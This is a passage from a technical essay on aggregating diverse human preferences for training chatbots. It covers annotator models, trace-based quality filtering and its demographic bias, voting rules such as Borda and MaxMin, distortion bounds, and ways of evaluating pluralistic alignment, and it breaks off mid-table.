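The following model is an illustration that nobody has tested. Suppose annotator $j$ belongs to demographic group $g$ and compares responses A and B for item $i$. Let $f_i$ be a list of differences between the responses, such as how much longer A is or whether only A refuses the request. The chance that the annotator prefers A is

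$$P_{ij}(A) = \sigma\big((\theta + \delta_g + u_j) \cdot f_i\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The terms in brackets are lists of tastes, one number for each kind of difference:

- $\theta$ is the average taste of the whole population.
- $\delta_g$ is how the group's average taste departs from that.
- $u_j$ is how the individual departs from the group.

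The first two terms correspond to the baseline and shift in the earlier decomposition. The personal term captures the part of the residual that persists across items. Earlier work gives some support for each. Fleisig and colleagues reduced prediction errors by adding demographics, and the personal term is a simple case of the annotator embeddings that Xu and Jurgens describe.

Suppose the responses differ only in length, A is 100 words longer, and $f_i$ is 1. If $\theta$ is −0.5, the group term $\delta_g$ is 0.3 and the personal term $u_j$ is −0.8, the total is −1.0 and the annotator has a 27% chance of preferring A. A member of the same group with a personal term of 0.6 would have a total of 0.4 and a 60% chance, so annotators who share a group term can still disagree.

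Traces enter only when the model learns from the ratings. Training minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,\ell_{ij} + \lambda_g \sum_g \lVert \delta_g \rVert^2 + \lambda_u \sum_j \lVert u_j \rVert^2$$

where $\ell_{ij}$ is the loss on one rating and $w_{ij}$, between 0 and 1, is its weight. The other two terms keep the group and personal departures small unless the data support larger ones, and the values of $\lambda$ control how strongly. Someone with few ratings therefore gets predictions close to their group's average, as with partial pooling.

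A developer could set $w_{ij}$ by giving annotators some items twice, with the responses swapped, and measuring how the chance of a consistent answer depends on how much of the text they read. The weights have to be set before training, because a model that could choose them could remove the loss on the ratings by setting every weight to zero. Requiring a fixed average weight wouldn't help much, because the model would give less weight to the ratings it predicted worst, which would include many sincere minority opinions.

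The advantage over filtering first is that the model can keep a person even when it gives no weight to one of their ratings. Their careful ratings of other items still determine $u_j$, which predicts what they would have chosen.

### Keeping opinion and reliability apart

A developer could predict recorded labels better by adding behavioural traces to the score itself. Alacam, Hoeken and Zarrieß (2024) found in *Eyes Don't Lie* that how long and how often people looked at parts of a text correlated with how hateful they rated it, and that adding gaze data improved a text-only model's predictions. In PreferRead, annotators who re-read something usually returned last to the response they chose, so a model could often predict the choice from the reading path alone.

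Behavioural traces exist only for items a person has already judged, but the useful predictions are for items they haven't. Including traces in the preference score also mixes opinions with reading habits. If slow readers in the training data happened to prefer short answers, the model could predict that preference for anyone who read slowly, including someone working in a second language. Traces are also ambiguous. *Disentangling Subjectivity and Uncertainty for Hate Speech Annotation and Modeling using Gaze* (Alacam, Hoeken, Säuberli and colleagues, 2025) found that gaze can indicate both a person's evaluation and their uncertainty.

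Opinion can still affect the weights by accident. People in PreferRead skipped more words in the response they rejected, so a rule that required them to read most of response B would disproportionately remove those who preferred A. Measuring the share of words read across both responses reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because people who reject a much longer response may still read a smaller share overall.

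ResponseRank treats an annotator's faster choices as stronger preferences, whereas a quality rule may treat them as careless. A developer who applied both could count a choice as a strong preference and then discount it for being quick. It would be more coherent to weight each choice by how much of the text the annotator read, and to infer preference strength from response time only when the annotator has read enough.

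Letting demographics set the weights would cause a different harm by penalising careful annotators for other people's carelessness. Suppose 10% of group 1's ratings and 30% of group 2's are careless, and a developer gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.7. A careful member of group 2 then loses 30% of their influence, while a careless member of group 1 keeps 90%. The developer would also gain little, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics did not predict who would be inconsistent.

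Population weights are a legitimate exception, because they correct for who took part and make no assumption about who was careful. If group $g$ makes up a share $\pi_g$ of the population, a developer can combine the two kinds of weight when estimating opinion on an item:

$$v_{ij} = \pi_g \, \frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_{k \in g} w_{ik}}$$

The sum covers everyone in the group who rated that item. Each group's weights add up to its population share, however many of its ratings the traces discount. If all of those raters have a weight of zero, the formula fails and the developer needs more ratings from that group.

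### One item, worked through

Suppose 20 people judge the responses about disciplining a pet, and the two groups are equally large in the population. Ten of the 12 people in group 1 (83%) prefer A, and 2 of the 8 in group 2 (25%) do. The raw share for A is 12 out of 20, or 60%, but weighting the groups equally gives 54%.

The traces then show that three people hardly read the responses. All three are in group 2, and one of them chose A. Removing their ratings leaves one vote for A out of five.

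| Treatment of the three ratings | Group 2's share for A | Standard error for group 2 | Raw share for A | Share with groups equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 25% | 0.15 | 60% | 54% |
| Give half weight | 23% | 0.16 | 62% | 53% |
| Remove | 20% | 0.18 | 65% | 52% |

The standard error for a share $p$ based on $n$ ratings is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, so it rises from $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75/8}$ to $\sqrt{0.20 \times 0.80/5}$. (The half-weight row uses the effective sample size, about 7.3.)

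Removing the ratings raises the raw share of support for A because group 2, which mostly opposes A, now has fewer votes. It lowers the equally weighted share because the remaining members of group 2 oppose A slightly more than the full group did. A developer who filtered the ratings and forgot to reweight would conclude that support for A had grown.

The result also depends heavily on which ratings the traces flag. If all three flagged people had chosen B, removing them would leave group 2 at 2 out of 5 and raise the equally weighted total to 62%. If two had chosen A, group 2 would fall to zero and the total would fall to 42%. With so few people in a group, an error in the quality rule can matter more than any refinement of the preference model.

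A joint model could use data from other items to predict how the three people would vote. Suppose it estimates their chances of preferring A at 20%, 30% and 40%. Adding the one remaining vote for A gives an expected 1.9 votes out of 8, or 24%, and an overall share of just under 54%. These predictions keep all eight members represented, but they are less certain than careful ratings would be, so the developer shouldn't report the standard error for eight real votes.

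For this one item, the change from 54% to 52% is small compared with the overall standard error of about 9 to 10 percentage points. Random errors tend to cancel over thousands of items, but the rule's errors won't cancel if it keeps discounting the same kind of person.

### How a quality rule can remove a group

Reading speed and mouse use depend on more than how careful an annotator is. People usually read more slowly in a second language, and many move a mouse more slowly as they get older. Phones have no cursor, and a blind annotator using a screen reader may never move one over the text. A rule that treats unusual traces as carelessness can remove many of these people, even if it uses no demographic information. The cleaned dataset then looks more consistent, and nothing in it shows whose opinions are missing.

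It is uncertain how closely the speed differences that Kaufmann and colleagues warn about correlate with age, language, disability or device in preference annotation. PreferRead can't settle this because all its participants were native English speakers who could use the mouse interface.

Fixed time limits are common. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes a dataset of harm ratings for AI-generated images in which annotators were flagged if they spent less than 20 minutes in total. Reviewers then checked their answers for formulaic patterns and for ratings made in less than 10 to 15 seconds between long pauses. A flagged person's data could be kept if they had written a thoughtful comment. Human review is a good safeguard, but the time limit still affects whose work is reviewed.

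Suppose careful readers in group 1 average 250 milliseconds per word, with a standard deviation of 50, while those in group 2 average 350, with a standard deviation of 70. If the times are roughly normally distributed, a rule that flags times below 200 milliseconds per word flags 16% of group 1's careful ratings and less than 2% of group 2's. A rule that flags times above 450 flags almost none of group 1's and about 8% of group 2's. Under the first rule, a slow reader can also skip much of the text before their average falls below the cutoff.

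Bias can enter before anyone applies a quality rule. PreferRead's software discards very short visits to a word. Someone with a hand tremor might keep moving on and off the same word, so their record would show text they had read as unread.

The time people spend on an item also varies with its content. Arcos and colleagues recorded people spending an average of 13.7 seconds on non-sexist memes and 17.6 seconds on memes that criticised sexism. A fixed minimum time would flag more ratings of the non-sexist memes, even if people were equally careful with both.

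### Setting and checking the rule

A better rule compares each rating with the same person's usual behaviour on similar items, much as ResponseRank compares times within one annotator. In the example above, a cutoff of two standard deviations faster than a person's own average would flag about 2% of careful ratings in each group. This rule requires enough ratings from each person to estimate their usual behaviour. The estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 25% with ten items per person, as in PreferRead, and by about 4% with 350, as in DICES-350.

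A threshold based on each person's usual behaviour can't catch someone who is always careless, so repeated items and items with an unmistakable answer are still necessary. They are also the fairest check on people whose traces are missing or unsuitable. Developers should mark a missing trace as missing, as Chaviaras and colleagues did with sensor readings, rather than count the text as unread. They can also record the type of device and offer an ordinary text interface to anyone who needs it, without requiring them to disclose a disability.

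The next check is the removal rate for each group. In the worked item it is 0 of 12 for group 1 and 3 of 8 for group 2. If the rule flagged three of the 20 people at random, all three would be in group 2 about 5% of the time, so one item is weak evidence of bias. The same difference across many annotators would be worth investigating.

A rule may remove more ratings from one group because that group was less careful, so unequal removal rates don't prove that the rule is unfair. Repeated items can help to show whether carefulness explains the difference. Suppose flagged ratings in group 1 match the same person's second answer 55% of the time, compared with 87% for unflagged ratings, and the figures in group 2 are 85% and 87%. The rule is then flagging unreliable answers in group 1 but mostly flagging a different way of reading in group 2, so it should have little or no effect on group 2's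 weights.

Developers should also publish results with and without the rule, both overall and by group. For the pet item, they would report 54% and 52%, along with group 2's fall from eight ratings to five. If the rule changes the majority, readers need to know that the answer depends on a judgment about who was paying attention. Aroyo and colleagues included the 19 discarded raters in the DICES-350 data, so anyone can make this comparison or apply a different rule and see whose opinions are restored.

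## Turning many opinions into one training signal

Someone who asks a chatbot how to discipline a pet will receive one answer, even if the developer has cleaned the ratings and can predict how every kind of user would judge the two responses. The developer therefore needs an aggregation rule, which turns many preferences into one decision or one training signal. Wu and Bodhwani accept that combining preferences can be useful when a system has to choose, but they treat finding one broadly acceptable answer as a different task from representing the range of opinion.

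### A slight majority and a strong minority

Suppose 70% of people prefer response A by 1 unit and 30% prefer response B by 3 units, where a unit is a gap of 1 between Bradley–Terry scores. The average preference is

$$0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$$

so B is ahead by 0.2. Now suppose the developer pools everyone's choices and fits a single Bradley–Terry model. The share of choices that go to A is

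$$0.7\,\sigma(1) + 0.3\,\sigma(-3) = 0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.047 = 0.526$$

The fitted gap is $\ln(0.526/0.474)$, or 0.10 in favour of A. The pooled model therefore prefers the response that gives people less on average.

This happens because the logistic curve flattens out. A preference of 1 unit moves a person's chance of choosing A from 50% to 73%, a change of 23 points. A preference of 3 units in the other direction moves it to 5%, a change of 45 points. The minority's preference is three times as strong but has only about twice the effect on its choices.

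More annotators would only measure the 52.6% more precisely, and the same figure could come from people who all prefer A by 0.10.

### Pooled choices as a Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) identified the rule that developers apply, usually without knowing it, when they pool choices in this way. If a dataset compares every pair of responses equally often, the fitted scores rank the responses as a Borda count would, a voting method that orders candidates by their average share of wins against the others.

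With two responses, the Borda count picks the one people chose more often. Adding a third response can change the winner. Of the ten annotators who judged the pet item, six preferred the response that rejects physical discipline (A) and four preferred the list of methods (B). Suppose we add a badly written version of the list (C), and the six rank the responses A, B, C while the four rank them B, C, A.

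| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Including C changes the reward model's highest-scoring response to B, although most people prefer A to B and nobody ranks C first. A developer's choice of which responses to compare therefore affects whose preferred response scores highest.

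Annotators could also exploit the rule. If the six claimed to prefer C to B, the averages would be 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, and A would win again. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count is well known for rewarding this kind of misreporting. Misreporting seems a small risk when paid annotators judge scattered items and never see each other's answers. An organised group giving feedback to a public chatbot would have a better chance of succeeding.

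Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling ranks responses in the same order as the average preference when people's departures from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. This condition could be roughly true of small differences in wording. It fails when one response matters a lot to a few people, as in their example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about other things than Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority and seriously harms the students who need the money.

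### How much the choices can hide

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far a training method can fall short of the highest achievable average utility. It gives each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and assumes that people choose according to their own Bradley–Terry model, in which a parameter $\beta$ controls how reliably they choose the response they prefer. The distortion of a method is the highest average utility that any response could provide, divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that the method can leave people with half the average utility that was achievable.

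If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

even with unlimited people. To see why, set $\beta$ to 5 and suppose that 20% of people get a utility of 1 from response A and nothing from any other. The remaining 80% get 0.1 from every response except A. In a comparison between A and any other response, the strong preferences of the few and the weak preferences of the many almost exactly balance, and A wins 50.1% of the time. Slightly different group sizes would make it exactly 50%. The votes then contain no sign that A is special, although its average utility is 0.20 and that of every other response is 0.08.

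| $\beta$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for a Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Reliable annotators make the problem worse because they nearly always choose the option they prefer, even when they prefer it only slightly, so their choices reveal little about how much they care.

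RLHF can do worse than the Borda limit because developers usually penalise a chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. The reward model fits common comparisons at the expense of rare ones. If the penalty limits the chatbot to two rarely compared responses, it may pick the wrong one. In the worst case, distortion grows exponentially with $\beta$.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion. It searches for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head votes. But it can still choose the wrong response in a particular case. In the example with 70% and 30%, A wins 52.6% of votes, so Nash learning would also choose A.

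These populations are mathematical constructions, and nobody knows how much average utility real chatbots lose. But the theory gives developers one practical reason to link each annotator's answers. If each person makes several comparisons, a method could in principle detect that the same few people keep choosing A and use that pattern to identify A as the better option. Gölz and colleagues show that the usual voting rules, including the Borda count and the rule behind Nash learning, do no better in the worst case with the extra comparisons, so developers would need a method designed to use the links between answers.

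### The rules on one set of numbers

The table below uses the same 70% and 30% groups. We assume that people get nothing from the response they like less, so A is worth 1 to each person in the larger group and B is worth 3 to each person in the smaller one.

| Rule | What the chatbot answers | Value to each person in the 70% | Value to each person in the 30% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
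| Pooled Bradley–Terry, fully optimised | Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Highest average | Always B | 0 | 3 | 0.90 |
| Protect the worst-off group | A 75% of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Jury with half its seats for each group | Always B | 0 | 3 | 0.90 |
| Match the shares of opinion | A 70% of the time | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

**Majority vote** is easy to explain, and it doesn't measure how strongly annotators feel, so nobody gains influence by exaggerating. But the minority's opinion doesn't affect the result, however strongly they hold it.

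Choosing the answer with **the highest average** is the utilitarian rule. Gölz and colleagues call good average results a minimal requirement and measure distortion against the average. In this example, the rule gives seven people in ten the answer they like less. It also gives more influence to people with intense preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

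**Protecting the worst-off group** is the aim of Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They prove that a model trained on a single reward must fall short of what a group could have had, and that their lower limit on the shortfall is larger for smaller and more distinctive groups. In a test with film reviews, most of the simulated annotators wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted short ones. The trained model wrote very positive reviews and ignored length. The researchers' alternative sorts the preferences into groups by their patterns, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the chatbot to raise the lowest group's reward:

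$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{u} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_u(x, y)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the chatbot's way of answering and $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$. The full objective also includes the usual penalty for moving far from the original model. *MPO* (2025) connects this objective to a weighted average of the groups' rewards with the least favourable weights possible. In the example, those weights are 75% for the larger group and 25% for the smaller.

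In the table, the group that cares less gets its preferred response, A, 75% of the time, because it needs A that often to reach the same value as the other group. This result depends on where each group's scale starts, but a Bradley–Terry model determines only the gaps between scores. If the developer instead equalises how much each group loses compared with its favourite response, A is chosen only 25% of the time, even though the preferences and the aim of protecting the worst-off group are the same.

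The rule is also sensitive to bad data. A cluster of careless annotators could look like a distinctive group with a low reward, and training would then focus on fitting the chatbot to the choices of people who had not read the responses.

With **a jury**, the developer openly chooses how much weight each group gets. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for classifying toxic comments in which a developer assigns seats to groups and the software fills them with annotators from the dataset. The software predicts each juror's rating and averages the ratings within the jury. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and takes the median result. If the jurors in the example rated how strongly they preferred A, a jury split equally between the two groups would favour B by 1 unit. A would win only if the smaller group had less than a quarter of the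 seats.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The moderators gave non-white jurors 2.9 times as large a share as in the original dataset and non-binary jurors 31.5 times as large a share. This changed 14% of the classifications. The software can also find the smallest change in a jury's composition that would reverse a decision, which shows how much the decision depends on who is on the jury. The drawback is that whoever chooses the composition has great power over the outcome. Multiplying a group's share by 31.5 also makes the result depend heavily on the few real annotators from that group, as a large population weight would.

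**Matching the shares of opinion**, the aim of distributional pluralism, avoids favouring one opinion over the others. However, each user still gets a single answer, which may be the one they dislike, and the average value is lower than if the chatbot always gave B. Gordon and colleagues object that a figure such as "40% disagree" leaves out who disagrees and why, which a developer may need to know before deciding.

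### Keeping a spread of scores

A reward model can retain some disagreement even if the chatbot must eventually choose. Siththaranjan and colleagues train one to give each response a mean score $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ instead of a single number. The chance that A beats B is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. A response that divides people should receive a large spread. A second version of the model gives each response a probability for every score on a fixed scale.

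The researchers tested both versions on the Helpful-Harmless dataset, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They did not give the models the instruction for each comparison. When they trained the first version on the helpfulness data alone, the text of the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores. The figure was 77% for the harmlessness data alone and 53% for the two together, so the model had detected that something outside the text was affecting which responses annotators chose.

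The spread also allowed a more cautious rule, which scored each response by the value at the bottom 1% of its distribution. This penalises responses that some annotators would strongly reject. The researchers tested the rule on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The second version had scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 32% of these prompts. The cautious rule reduced this to 13%, compared with 25% for a standard reward model. Accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness stayed at 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

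This is good evidence that a spread of scores contains useful information, but weaker evidence about differences between people's values, because the disagreement in the test came from two sets of instructions. The bottom-1% rule is itself an aggregation rule, and it nearly gives a veto to whoever dislikes a response most.

### Different answers for different groups

A developer can avoid part of the choice by giving different people different answers. In the example, each group would receive its favourite, and the average value would rise to 1.6. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method for doing this when groups overlap, for example when one person is a woman, a parent and over 50. Training a separate chatbot for every combination would leave very little data for each one.

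The method learns one set of answers that depends on all of a user's group memberships. It guarantees that, for every group on the developer's list, no fixed mix of responses would be much more popular with that group than the answers its members receive. Each annotator needs to make only one comparison. The number of annotators required grows slowly as the list gets longer, but it doubles if the smallest group is half the size.

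The researchers tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. Distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Applying the method to a chatbot would require it to know a user's groups when it replies, which raises privacy concerns. The benefit also depends on how well group membership predicts preferences. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if the two are unrelated, the worst case is no better than with one answer for everyone. Demographics have been poor predictors of individual judgments in the studies of offensive language, so groups based on stated preferences may work better than groups based on age or gender.

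### Recovering the average from response times

Response times offer another way to find the average preference, and they do not require any information about who the annotators are. Echenique and colleagues assume that people decide according to the drift-diffusion model, in which stronger preferences lead to faster choices. An ordinary count treats every choice of A as +1 and every choice of B as −1. Their method multiplies each of these votes by a weight that depends on the decision time:

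$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i \, w_a(t_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the vote, $t_i$ is the time, and $a$ is the decision threshold, representing how cautious people are. The researchers derive a weight $w_a$ that makes a person's weighted vote equal, on average, the difference in value between the two responses for that person, whether the preference is weak or strong. Averaging the weighted votes over everyone therefore gives the population's average preference, whatever the mix of opinions, even if each person votes only once.

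The weights fall quickly with time. With a threshold of 1 and a time unit of ten seconds, as in the earlier illustration, the formula gives the following values.

| Decision time | Weight of the vote |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 4.0 |
| 5 seconds | 1.0 |
| 10 seconds | 0.16 |
| 20 seconds | 0.004 |

In the 70/30 example, the minority's quick votes for B would count for more than the majority's slower votes for A, and the method would correctly put B ahead. If the model is right, a developer with enough data could always find the response with the highest average, which would reduce the distortion to 1.

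The steep weights also make the method vulnerable to careless clicks, because a careless two-second click counts about 26 times as much as a considered ten-second choice. Purely random clicks would add a lot of noise, though they would cancel out over a large dataset. A habit of quickly choosing the longer response would bias the training signal towards longer responses.

The method also assumes that everyone has the same threshold, which it estimates from how often very fast decisions occur. Echenique and colleagues show that if thresholds differ, the estimate approaches the lowest one in the population, so a few hasty people could set the scale for everyone. They suggest estimating a separate threshold for each observable group, such as people who used the same interface or came from the same demographic pool. This would be a rare case of using demographics and behavioural traces together,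 with people's backgrounds used to interpret their decision times. The method would still treat everyone within a group as equally cautious.

The researchers can correct for a fixed delay before people start deciding, but reading times for chatbot responses vary, as noted earlier.

The test on real people used 13,793 choices about money from 98 participants. In each, a participant could take between 0.50 and 9.50 today or wait up to a year for 10. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices and averaged the results to get a target. They then removed the participants' identities, drew random samples of the choices, and tried to recover the target from them.

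The estimate could be compared with the target only in direction, meaning the relative importance of money and delay. With 5,000 choices, the method with response times reached a cosine similarity of about 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match, while pooled choices levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. Response times thus reduced the angular error from between 6 and 7 degrees to under 4, improving an estimate that was already close. The target came from choices alone, so it may also mix strength of preference with caution if people's thresholds differed.

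### Whether one person's strength is comparable with another's

Even a perfect version of the method would produce only an average. It would give the same result for the divided population, where 70% prefer A, as for one where everyone preferred B by 0.2, so the training signal would not show that anyone preferred A. Response times can correct the balance between a minority with strong preferences and a majority with weak ones, but the resulting average doesn't represent either group.

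Echenique and colleagues relate their work to Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting rule can meet a few basic conditions at once when voters only rank the options. Measuring how strongly voters prefer one option to another can avoid this problem, provided that a unit of preference means the same for everyone. The method assumes this by using a shared threshold, and the assumption cannot be confirmed from the response times.

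The answer in the example depends on this assumption. Someone might argue that every person's preference should count equally, and rescale everyone's gap to 1. The average would then be 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4 in favour of A, which agrees with the majority vote. A developer who uses an average is deciding, perhaps without noticing, whether the minority's 3 units are really three times as important as another person's 1. That is partly a question about people's minds and partly an ethical question about how much influence stronger preferences should have.

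### Training models under different rules

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how several of these decisions change what a trained model writes. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific. Each person read five chatbot responses to prompts about gender and rated each response on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each response, and in 85% of cases they did not all give the same rating.

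The researchers then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, using five methods to handle disagreement among raters. An AI judge scored the toxicity of the new responses from 0 to 1.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | −0.039 |

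Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority vote did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal. But averaging the ratings worked almost as well, even though an average also removes disagreement. Majority vote seems to lose information about how strong people's judgments are. If three people rate a response 3, 3 and 5 for toxicity, the majority label is 3 and the third person's warning is lost, while the average keeps part of it.

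The amount of training data may also affect the results. Keeping every rating provides about three times as many labels as keeping one per response, and requiring unanimity discards most responses. A fairer comparison would give each method the same number of labels. Reducing toxicity is also a different goal from representing opinion, particularly when people disagree about what is toxic. A single AI model judged what counted as an improvement, although it agreed with two human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses.

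Training on different groups' ratings made a smaller difference. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's, less than half the 0.084 gap between keeping every rating and taking the majority vote. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. Agreement within each of these groups was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44.

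Ali and colleagues also report that men rated responses "18% less toxic" than women did. That figure comes from an odds ratio, so it means that men had 18% lower odds of giving a higher toxicity rating, a smaller difference than the wording suggests.

The rating scale had a moderate effect. Training on the original five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 after the researchers merged them into three categories and 0.198 after they reduced them to two. The two-category version also left out neutral ratings, so it had less data. These results fit the case for recording degrees of preference, although nobody in the study used a shorter scale, and people might answer differently on one.

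The training method also made a large difference. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a chatbot on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the chatbot writes several responses to each prompt and learns from how their scores compare. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020. This gap shows that a developer could blame an aggregation rule for a failure caused by the optimiser. It does not establish that DPO is generally better for plural preferences, because it comes from a single comparison and the two methods need data in different formats and have many settings.

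DPO reduced toxicity by 0.243 when the researchers trained for that alone, about 1.5 times the reduction when they also trained for emotional awareness. Emotional awareness improved by similar amounts whether or not they combined the two goals. A developer who puts several values into one training signal has to decide how to weigh them against each other, even if every annotator agrees about each one.

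## Testing whether the result represents the range of opinion

A chatbot can become less toxic or more helpful and still leave out much of what people think. What counts as representing their opinions depends on which kind of pluralism its developer was aiming for, and each kind needs its own test.

### A test for each aim

Wu and Bodhwani propose two scores for a chatbot meant to cover the defensible views on a question. Coverage is the share of the views people support that the answer includes. Validity is the share of the views in the answer that people support. Using coverage alone would reward a chatbot for listing every position it could generate. Suppose a survey finds four supported views on disciplining pets, and a chatbot gives five views, including three of those four. Its coverage is 3/4 and its validity is 3/5.

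Before calculating either score, someone has to merge paraphrases and decide when two differently worded views match. AI judges could do this cheaply, but Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking their decisions against human judgments, especially on views that may be unfamiliar to the judge.

For a chatbot meant to follow a stated perspective, the test is whether the instruction moves its answers closer to those of people who hold that perspective:

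$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, H_g) - D(P_g, H_g)$$

Here $H_g$ is the distribution of answers among real members of group $g$, $P_0$ is the model's distribution with no instruction, $P_g$ is its distribution when told to answer as a member of the group, and $D$ is a measure of distance. Suppose 30% of a group prefers response A and the model chooses A 60% of the time by default. If the instruction lowers that to 0%, the model's rate has changed by 60 points but is still 30 points from the group's, so $\Delta_g$ is zero.

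Wu and Bodhwani also suggest rewording the instruction and including questions that different groups answer in nearly the same way. A model that produces a large difference on those questions is probably exaggerating a stereotype. Some perspectives, such as prioritising access for people with limited mobility, have no survey results to compare with. A developer could instead ask people who hold that view to judge the answers.

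### Distance between predicted and observed shares

For a chatbot meant to match a population's shares of opinion, a common measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

Total variation distance is the proportion of answers that would have to change for the predicted shares to match the actual ones. Suppose people choose three answers in the proportions 70%, 20% and 10%, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance is half of 0 + 0.1 + 0.1, or 0.1. A prediction of 60%, 30% and 10% has the same distance but doesn't leave out the answer that one person in ten chose. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend reporting missing answers separately. When there are only two responses, the distance is the gap between the predicted and actual share for either response.

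Unlike total variation distance, Wasserstein distance takes the order of the answers into account. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) defines it as the minimum total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. On a rating scale, movement is the share of answers moved multiplied by the number of steps they move.

| | B much better | B slightly better | About the same | A slightly better | A much better | Total variation | Wasserstein |
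|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% | – | – |
| Model 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Model 2 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Both models misplace 20% of the answers, Model 1 by one step and Model 2 by four. Model 2 therefore predicts a group that strongly prefers B when no such group exists. The calculation assumes that all steps are equal, but annotators may not use the scale that way.

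### A perfect average that hides failure

Wu and Bodhwani give an example of two equally large groups whose opinions a model reverses.

| | Real share for A | Predicted share for A | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Group 2 | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The model's overall score is perfect, but a chatbot that used its predictions to tailor answers would give 80% of the people in each group the response they like less. Measuring each group separately exposes the error. A model can also make this error within a group, getting the total for women right but reversing the opinions of younger and older women. Developers should therefore check the smallest groups that have enough annotators to give a useful estimate.

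Averaging over items can also hide failures. In the three datasets that Wang and colleagues used, only 17% of items were closely split, with between 40% and 60% of people calling the text offensive, so an overall score mostly reflects texts on which people largely agreed. When prompted models reasoned about demographic profiles, the squared error in their estimates of overall opinion fell by 0.026 on the closely split items and 0.014 on the rest.

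### Whether the added information made the difference

A model given annotators' demographics or behavioural traces should at least predict their preferences better than a model given only the text. If it does, the next step is to find out why, because a profile can improve predictions just by identifying the individual annotator.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this on five datasets of ratings, training a language model 30 times in each setting. When the test used new texts but annotators already seen in training, adding each person's age, gender, race and education improved predictions. Adding an ID number for each annotator improved them much more, and combining the profile with the ID made little further difference. Neither the profile nor the ID helped when the annotators were new. The profiles had mainly improved predictions for people whose combination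 of attributes was unique in the test, which supports the earlier suspicion that models use detailed profiles to identify individuals.

Many published results come only from testing models on annotators who also appear in the training data. Xu and colleagues, for example, used separate texts to train and test DEM-MoE but allowed the same people to appear in both sets. Testing on new items also requires care. Wu and colleagues kept every country's version of a survey question on the same side of the split, so that a model could not be trained on the French answers to a question and then tested on the German answers as if the question were new.

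Shuffling shows whether a model depends on the real link between people and their answers:

| Shuffle | What stays the same | What an unchanged score suggests |
|---|---|---|
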